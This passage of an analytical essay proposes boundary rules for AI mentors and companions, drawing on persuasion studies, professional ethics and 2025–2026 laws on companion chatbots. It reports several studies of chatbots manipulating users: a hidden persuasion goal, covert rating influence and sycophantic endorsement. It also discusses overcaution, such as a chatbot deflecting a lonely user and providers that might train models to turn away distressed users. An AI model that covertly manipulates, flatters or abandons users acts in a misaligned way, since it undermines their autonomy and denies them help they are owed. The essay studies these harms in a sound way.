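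A weakness of this design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, arguing for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second try anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random each time would have been more convincing. They also inferred that people were unaware of the influence because people found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, which is only indirect evidence.

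Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran a much larger study with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In most groups, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal related to public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured participants' beliefs before and after, then gave them a chance to commit money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. Only counting tactics in a transcript could therefore overestimate or underestimate their effect. Some of the persuasion may come from good arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in text conversations. Participants were not told which they were talking to.

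Ordinary advice, with no hidden goal, has had weaker or even opposite effects. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than human advisers, and it endorsed what they were doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for the humans. But donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. The trial was too small to exclude a modest effect, but it shows that people are not always more influenced by an adviser they trust more.

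*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings in 30 economic and social decisions. The 1,500 participants first said which way they leaned. The AI then raised 63% more arguments for that side than against it, but people who had started on opposite sides still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. More than four-fifths of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. Accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a correct answer. The AI seems to have told people things they had not considered, even while flattering them. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it even more flattering, the effect shrank.

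A change of mind after talking to an AI is therefore not enough to show undue influence, and neither is a refusal to change. Most of these studies also involved strangers and short conversations, without the long relationship that the legal presumption depends on. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its 992 participants sought relationship advice from an AI on only five consecutive days, far less than Miss Allcard's eight years. Repeated contact had more effect than personalisation on how close they felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was.

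### Whether people may choose to defer

Most of the users in Sharma and colleagues' data asked Claude for the judgements it gave them, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" This supports a serious objection to treating such conversations as harmful. Adults let surgeons, accountants and spouses decide things for them, and some join religious orders and vow obedience. A busy woman who lets an AI write to her landlord may be saving her attention for things she cares about more. If she prefers to hand over other decisions too, a researcher who calls this disempowerment may simply be replacing her judgement with their own.

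Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They do not count deference as harmful in itself, and they concede that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". But influence can produce a wish to defer. In the trial by Shi and colleagues, five minutes with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI next time, even if they had not chosen one at first. The new preference may be genuine, since people often discover what they like by trying it. Even so, the result shows that we cannot tell from a user's present wish to rely on an AI whether she came to rely on it freely.

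A fairer test is whether people later endorse what they did. For their answer to count for much, they should give it after some time has passed, away from the influencer, knowing the relevant facts and with a real chance to change course. The Court of Appeal applied something like this test to Miss Allcard. It gave little weight to her willingness while she was under vows, but counted against her the years she stayed silent after leaving, because by then she could have objected.

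The thumbs-up ratings fail this test because users gave them inside the conversation. The false beliefs show that the facts matter as well. A man who cut off his brother because a chatbot agreed that the brother was spying on him will endorse the decision as long as he believes the spying happened. Regret can also mislead, since someone may take good advice to change jobs, see the new firm collapse a month later, and wish she had never asked.

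An experiment could separate the adviser's effect from this ordinary regret. Suppose a provider randomly assigns people facing a real decision to one of two AI mentors. One gives a verdict as soon as they ask, and the other first helps them work out what matters to them. A month later, an independent interviewer shows each person the goals they wrote down at the start and the best case against what they did, then asks whether they stand by their decision. If 20% of the first group and 8% of the second don't, the quick verdicts probably account for the extra 12 percentage points.

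A reviewer can also ask one person the same questions. If the woman who cut off her sister has heard her sister's side, reread what she wanted in March and still stands by the message, the reviewer should accept that the decision was hers.

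## Which rules should bind an AI mentor or companion

A reviewer can judge a conversation only after it has happened. A provider needs rules beforehand, and the helping professions have many it could borrow. Three questions help to decide whether a particular rule should carry over to AI:

1. What harm does the rule prevent?
2. Could an AI mentor or an AI companion do the same harm?
3. Who can prevent it, the model in conversation or the provider?

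A professional boundary rule applies unchanged to an AI mentor or companion if the AI can cause the same harm the rule is meant to prevent and the model can avoid that harm by what it writes. If only the provider can prevent the harm, the duty is the provider's. If the harm takes a different form in AI, the rule needs changing, and if software cannot cause the harm at all, the rule doesn't apply.

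Therapists decline expensive gifts partly because a gift can leave them feeling indebted. A model has no use for a gift such as a watch and owes no favour in return, so the rule does not apply to it. If a user buys her companion a virtual necklace, the money goes to the provider, so the rule against selling to clients covers the purchase.

| Rule for human helpers | Harm it prevents | AI mentor | AI companion | Who has to act |
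|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sex or romance with a client | Exploited trust and spoiled help | Holds | Lapses for adults who choose romance, holds for minors | Model, with the provider checking ages |
| Stay within your competence and refer people on | Damage the client cannot see | Holds | Holds | Model, with the provider testing it |
| Leave the client's decisions to the client | Choices that are not the client's own | Holds | Holds | Model |
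| Keep confidences | Exposure, and fear of speaking freely | Passes to the provider | Passes to the provider | Provider |
| Take no commissions and sell clients nothing extra | Biased advice | Passes to the provider | Passes to the provider, which may still charge an open price | Provider |
| Do not abandon a client | A sudden loss of support | Passes to the provider | Passes to the provider | Provider |
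| Avoid second roles | Divided loyalty | Changes: the mentor says when the role is shifting | Changes: users may mix roles, but the provider may not sell romance as treatment | Both |
| Say little about yourself | Clients who end up looking after the helper | Changes: no invented life or needs | Changes: fiction is fine, but pleas are not | Model |
| Finish when the client no longer needs you | Help that drags on for the helper's gain | Changes: regular reviews | Lapses, though every goodbye should be easy | Both |
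| Keep limited hours | A tired helper, and a client who never tries things alone | Changes: pauses that the user sets | Lapses, though users may still set limits | Provider |
| Decline expensive gifts | A helper who feels indebted | Lapses | Lapses | Nobody |

The provider should be legally responsible even where the model has to act, because the provider trained the model and a court can make the provider pay.

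The test works only if the person applying it identifies every reason for a rule. Someone who thought counsellors kept office hours only so they could rest would drop the rule for AI, and would miss that clients benefit from having a week to try things on their own. The answers also depend on what AI systems are like now. If a future system could suffer, it might have real needs to disclose, and the rule about self-disclosure would have to change again.

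### Whether the role should decide the rules

Several rules differ between mentors and companions. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) offers a general explanation. It describes four functions a relationship can serve: care (help given according to need), transaction (fair exchange), hierarchy (one person guiding another) and mating (romance and sex). People expect some of these functions in each kind of relationship and object to others. For instance, friends help each other without tracking who owes whom, and a boss may give an employee orders but not flirt with her.

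In one example from Earp and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the topic and recommends that he look for other resources. This would look like a fault in a wellness app that screens people for mental health problems, but Earp and colleagues think it might seem reasonable from a maths tutor. Still, a human maths teacher who heard the same thing would at least say something kind and suggest someone to talk to, so the tutoring role does not fully excuse the chatbot's reply.

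In these terms, a mentor combines care with some hierarchy, and a companion offers care and sometimes mating. Both relationships also rest on a transaction between the user and the provider. Earp and colleagues compare this arrangement to parents hiring a nanny. If the parents had to let the nanny go, they would prepare their child for the loss because they care about the child. A provider has no such built-in concern for its users, which is a good reason to write down its duties.

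Earp and colleagues note that their model describes what people expect but does not show that those expectations are right. People may also have few settled expectations of AI companions. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) were unsure of the implicit rules, and some wondered whether it was ethical to have a human partner and an AI partner at once. Because one chat can move between mentoring and companionship, a rule that depends on the role also requires someone to notice when the role changes.

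An earlier proposal starts from values that apply to all relationships. In 2024 Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, asked what makes a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate. They meant only "not inappropriate", so that users could decide for themselves what more they wanted from it. They took four values from human relationships (benefit, personal growth, autonomy and care) and matched them to four risks:

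- An assistant can harm a user directly, for example with bad advice.
- Constant agreement can stop a user from growing.
- An assistant can exploit a user's emotional dependence.
- A provider can let people come to rely on a product without committing itself to their needs.

Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never design assistants to create emotional dependence, and that they look for ways to test for it. They also suggest therapists' professional norms as a template, because these combine friendliness with emotional distance. That combination suits a mentor, but a companion's user wants closeness, which emotional distance would take away. They leave some hard questions open, such as whether providers should limit the time people spend with an assistant. Five of the paper's six authors worked for Google, but the paper is research and doesn't bind the company.

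The two approaches fit together fairly well. The rules on competence and on leaving decisions to the user apply to both mentors and companions, so they can serve as the minimum that Manzini and colleagues were looking for. The rules on romance and on ending the relationship depend on the role.

### Treating chatbots only as tools

Some people would avoid the problem by building chatbots only as tools. In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should build and market robots as things they own, because treating machines as persons wastes care and blurs human responsibility. British government guidance on AI products for schools similarly warns against systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood" or try to cultivate personal relationships with users, according to Tech Policy Press.

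The argument is that simulated affection causes much of the trouble, including guilt about logging off and unearned trust in the system, so designers who removed the affection would need few of the other rules. This is largely right for an AI mentor, which can help someone prepare for an interview without saying it missed them.

But a plain manner may not prevent attachment. A chatbot that is consistently empathic and agreeable can feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). People will also keep asking tools for personal advice, such as whether to leave a husband, and the tools will need some way to answer. Applying the tool view to companions would effectively ban them.

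### What strict limits could cost lonely people

Earp and colleagues also note that people with severe social anxiety or a history of trauma, or who live somewhere remote, may find support in a companion that they cannot get elsewhere, and that some may use it to practise for human relationships. A ban would do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives. The Chinese users who lost their AI partners in July 2026 show that this harm is real.

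The weight of this objection depends partly on how much companions help, and trials of up to a month have found only small average effects in either direction. The objection also applies to some rules much more than others. A lonely man loses something if his companion must forget him every night or may never write anything affectionate, but he loses nothing if it stops begging him to stay, if advertisers never see what he confides, or if the provider has to give him a month's notice before closing. Companions for adults should therefore have strict rules against exploitation but only light limits on affection.

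### Rules with no human model

AI systems also create problems that the professions never had to write rules for. A counsellor remembers the outline of what a client said and keeps brief notes, but an AI system may be able to quote a sentence from four months ago, at any hour and in any persona. Users should be able to see, correct and delete what it has stored, and a confession made to one persona should not turn up in another unless the user wants it to. A mentor needs to remember goals, decisions and progress. A companion may also need to remember details such as the name of the user's dog, because being remembered is part of what users enjoy. Both should check that old information is still true before relying on it, for instance by asking the user.

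Changes of persona are a second new problem. An AI's character can change while its name and voice stay the same, which does not happen with a human helper. Earp and colleagues explain that when Replika stopped returning sexual advances, its relationship with users went from one of care and mating to one of care alone, and the users had no say. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) names this power in its title. A provider should give notice of such a change and explain in plain words how the system will treat people differently. "Improved conversation quality" would not be enough. Users need this explanation because the change may affect their bond with a companion or the meaning of a mentor's advice. For example, a user should be told if the old version of her mentor rarely praised her work and the new one praises everyone's.

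The last problem is that a model can repeat the same error across millions of conversations. A counsellor who is too quick to recommend divorce may damage a few dozen marriages in a career. Other counsellors are too slow to recommend it, so mistakes across the profession partly offset each other, and a client can get a second opinion. Everyone who uses the same model gets the same bias, and asking again in a new window does not give them an independent opinion.

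Suppose two million people a year ask an AI mentor whether to leave their partners, and a new version recommends leaving in 12% of cases instead of 9%. The new version would tell 60,000 more people a year to leave, and nobody reading a single transcript would notice the change. A provider should therefore ask every new version the same set of personal questions before release, compare its answers with the old version's, and release it to a small share of users first.

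If a model has given dangerous advice, such as a wrong schedule for stopping a drug, the provider should find and warn the users who received it, as carmakers notify owners about faulty brakes. The warning should appear inside the chat, since someone else could read an email about the user's antidepressants.

### What the law requires for adults

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). New York and California have since added stricter laws for minors. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

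| Measure | Status | Whom it protects | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | Users of all ages | Tell users that they are talking to AI, and respond to suicidal thoughts |
| California's SB 243 | In force | All ages, with extra duties for minors | Much the same, plus a right to sue |
| Companion laws in ten other states | Hawaii's in force, the other nine start in 2027 | All ages, with extra duties for minors in all but Rhode Island | Much the same, and usually measures against manipulating minors |
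| State laws on AI therapy | Passed in at least eight states | Mostly all ages | Limits on AI therapy or on claiming to provide it |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September, main duties start in July 2027 | Under-18s | Memory off by default, time limits, audits |
| New York's S9051B | Signed in October, starts on 1 January 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the provider has not checked | Twelve banned features |
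| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Users of emotionally interactive AI, with stricter rules for minors | Safeguards against dependence and harmful content |
| European Union's KIDS Act | Proposed in September, not yet law | Under-18s | No design likely to create emotional dependence |

Legal definitions of AI companions are often broad enough to include mentors. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, New York's 2025 law covers systems that retain information from earlier chats, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. An AI mentor with a memory could easily do all three. The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any system with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with a few exceptions such as customer service bots. Anyone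 injured by a breach of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

For adults, these laws require little beyond disclosure and a plan for suicidal users. The plan matches the professional rule on competence and referral. Disclosure prevents a deception like Father Justin's, but it may do little for users who are attached to a companion they already know is artificial. The common duties that Tobey and colleagues identify do not include notice before a companion shuts down or a ban on commissions. Older consumer law may fill some of the gap. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

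The laws on AI therapy protect adults more directly. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee restrict AI from providing mental health services, according to the law firm Dechert, while several other states mainly restrict what a product may claim to be. These laws work well against an app that advertises itself as a therapist, but less well against a mentor that gradually drifts into therapy, because it can spend six weeks discussing a user's grief without ever claiming to treat anyone. A nervous provider might respond by training its model to turn away anyone who sounds upset, a failure that the Brown psychologists called abandonment.

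China's rules are aimed at companions. They cover AI that simulates human personality in "continuous emotional interactions", according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), so a mentor that kept strictly to work would probably fall outside them. Providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency among the risks the authorities had in mind. Anyone drafting a similar rule should plan for people already dependent when it takes effect.

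### New York and California on minors

New York's new law goes furthest in restricting what a chatbot may write. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans twelve features. Some are hard to defend, such as encouraging a child to keep secrets or avoid professional help. Others are ordinary parts of conversation, such as flattering a minor, expressing personal opinions even when the minor asks for them, and asking unsolicited questions about the minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response.

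Another clause bans replies that imply "a personal relationship, professional relationship, or an authority figure role". The first of these is aimed at companions, but the other two describe a mentor. A 16-year-old who asks an AI tutor whether her essay is any good wants an opinion from something in a teacher's role. The law exempts research and technical assistants only if they cannot discuss anything else, so most general mentors don't qualify. The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The group represents companies that would bear the cost of complying, but the law's wording supports its complaint.

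Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa quotes one of the forum's examples, in which a chatbot answers a child's confession with "I'm proud of you for telling me that". A regulator might see this reply as either kindness or illegal flattery.

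California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, has a similar list but a different standard. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), providers must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. The chatbot may not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, but the child may still seek comfort from it. It may not give praise out of proportion to the context, so a mentor can still say that an essay is good. Providers must also assess risks before each major release and submit to independent audits.

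The difference in standards matters because even a well-trained model will sometimes fail. Suppose a provider has a million conversations a day with minors in New York, and one in 100,000 contains a banned reply, or ten a day. New York's ban applies to features that produce such replies "at any point" in an interaction, and the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each reply separately, the provider could owe up to $250,000 a day even though its model complied in 99.999% of conversations. California's standard suits rare errors better, because a provider can show that it tested the model and fixed the problems it found. New York's standard gives a provider a stronger reason to reduce errors, but also a stronger reason to refuse anything close to what the law bans.

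California also limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. The time-limit clause makes no exception for a child in distress, but a separate crisis protocol applies, and a provider could use it to help a child reach a crisis line after ordinary chat has ended.

### The memory dilemma

New York, California and the European Commission all want to limit what chatbots remember about minors. Memory can make a system seem to know a child, and it creates a record of the child's private troubles. But forgetting can also be dangerous. Roeingh describes a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day to a system that remembers nothing.

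New York's law bars a chatbot from using health or personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. That clause has no exception for safety. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that Brinsa repeats, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it, and the chatbot might break the law by warning her.

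California switches memory off by default for minors but exempts information needed for a child's safety. Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act similarly bars companions and general chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations except where safety requires it. These exceptions are better than none, but a provider cannot always tell in advance which remarks will matter for safety, so it may keep everything.

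As a compromise, the provider could store a short safety note, such as "allergic to peanuts" or "mentioned suicide on 3 March", and delete the rest. The child could see the note, and the provider would not use it for advertising or in the persona's small talk. Software would still miss some warnings and record some jokes as threats. For an adult's mentor, a ban on memory would do more harm than good, because nobody can review eight weeks of work with a system that erases its records each night.

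The KIDS Act targets designs "likely to create emotional dependencies", but Roeingh asks how a provider could predict this before release when the harm may take months to emerge. To comply, a provider would need trials lasting much longer than a month. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve the Act, and either could rewrite the clause.

### What companies have promised

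Some providers have published rules of their own. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The same month, OpenAI announced it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

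Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while helping the person find other support. This comes close to what a good counsellor does. But Claude has to guess what the person would endorse, which is hard to do from one side of a conversation.

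These rules cover adults, while most of the stricter laws do not. They are also more detailed than the laws about what a model should do when a user is lonely. But a company can rewrite its own rules, and no outside board can suspend it for breaking them. Even the ICF, which sanctions very few coaches, has a review board that hears complaints. A provider could make its promises more credible by publishing how often its models break them and letting outsiders repeat the tests.

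### Eight weeks of nightly talks

Suppose a 35-year-old man starts using an AI mentor to help him settle into a new job as a hospital ward manager. He writes to it every night for eight weeks, usually for half an hour after his partner has gone to bed. At first he asks about rotas and difficult staff. In the third week he mentions that his partner resents his hours. By the sixth week he is writing mostly about her, and he has stopped meeting a friend on Thursdays. On the last night, after a quarrel, he asks, "Should I leave my partner?"

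The mentor should do much of its work before that night. In the third week it could point out that the subject has changed, ask whether he wants to talk about his relationship as well, and remind him that it hears only his side. In a review after four weeks, it could ask whether the talks are still helping. In the sixth week it could ask what happened to Thursdays. The number of nights alone would not justify a warning, since a new manager may have a lot to learn.

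When he asks the question, the mentor should first find out whether he is safe. If his partner hits him or controls his money, it should help him reach a domestic violence service and plan his next steps, not send him to talk things over with her.

If he is safe, the mentor still has a distorted picture of the relationship. Suppose 16 of the 56 evenings were bad, and he wrote about his partner on 14 of those but on only 6 of the other 40. Then 70% of the mentor's stored entries about her come from bad evenings, although only 29% of the evenings were bad. A longer memory would not correct this, because the additional entries would be skewed in the same way.

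In a good reply, the mentor would tell him that it has heard about her mostly after arguments. It could remind him that in the second week he called her the reason he had dared to apply for the job, and ask what has changed and what he would need to see to stay. It could add that he doesn't have to decide at midnight, and offer to help him plan a talk with her or find a couples' counsellor. He could also ring the friend he used to meet on Thursdays.

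He may object that the mentor knows him better than anyone. After eight weeks, refusing to say more would be evasive. The mentor could tell him what it has noticed, for example that he has mentioned four times that he wants children and she does not, and that this seems to trouble him more than the quarrels do. It should not tell him whether to leave or stay.

Here the mentor's only information about the other person comes from the user's complaints, the user has come to trust it a great deal, and the same model is answering the same question for many other people. Together, these reasons justify withholding a verdict, even though a human mentor might give one and an adult who asks for one is arguably entitled to it. An opinion would be fine if the user had asked which of two job offers to take.

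If he had been writing to a romantic companion, the conflict of interest would be much worse, because the character would be his partner's rival. Instead of telling him that he will always have the character, the companion should step out of the fiction, say that it cannot advise him fairly on this, and encourage him to talk to a person.

The provider has duties too. It should not show him advertisements for divorce lawyers or dating apps. Before releasing the mentor, it should have run this conversation many times, varying each partner's sex and whether the user began by praising or criticising the other. This could have revealed whether the mentor recommended leaving more often to women than to men with the same story, a fault that no single user could see.

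Very few of these boundary norms are law. In New York, a man who talks to an AI mentor for half an hour at night would get a notice at the start of each session that he was talking to AI. He would not get the three-hour reminder because his sessions are too short. If he were 17 and asking about a girlfriend, S9051B would bar the mentor from using anything personal he had said on earlier nights. The mentor might also avoid asking whether he was afraid of her, since that is a question about his emotions.

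The next evening, the mentor should ask whether he slept and whether he has talked to anyone. If he would rather talk about rotas, it should help him with them.
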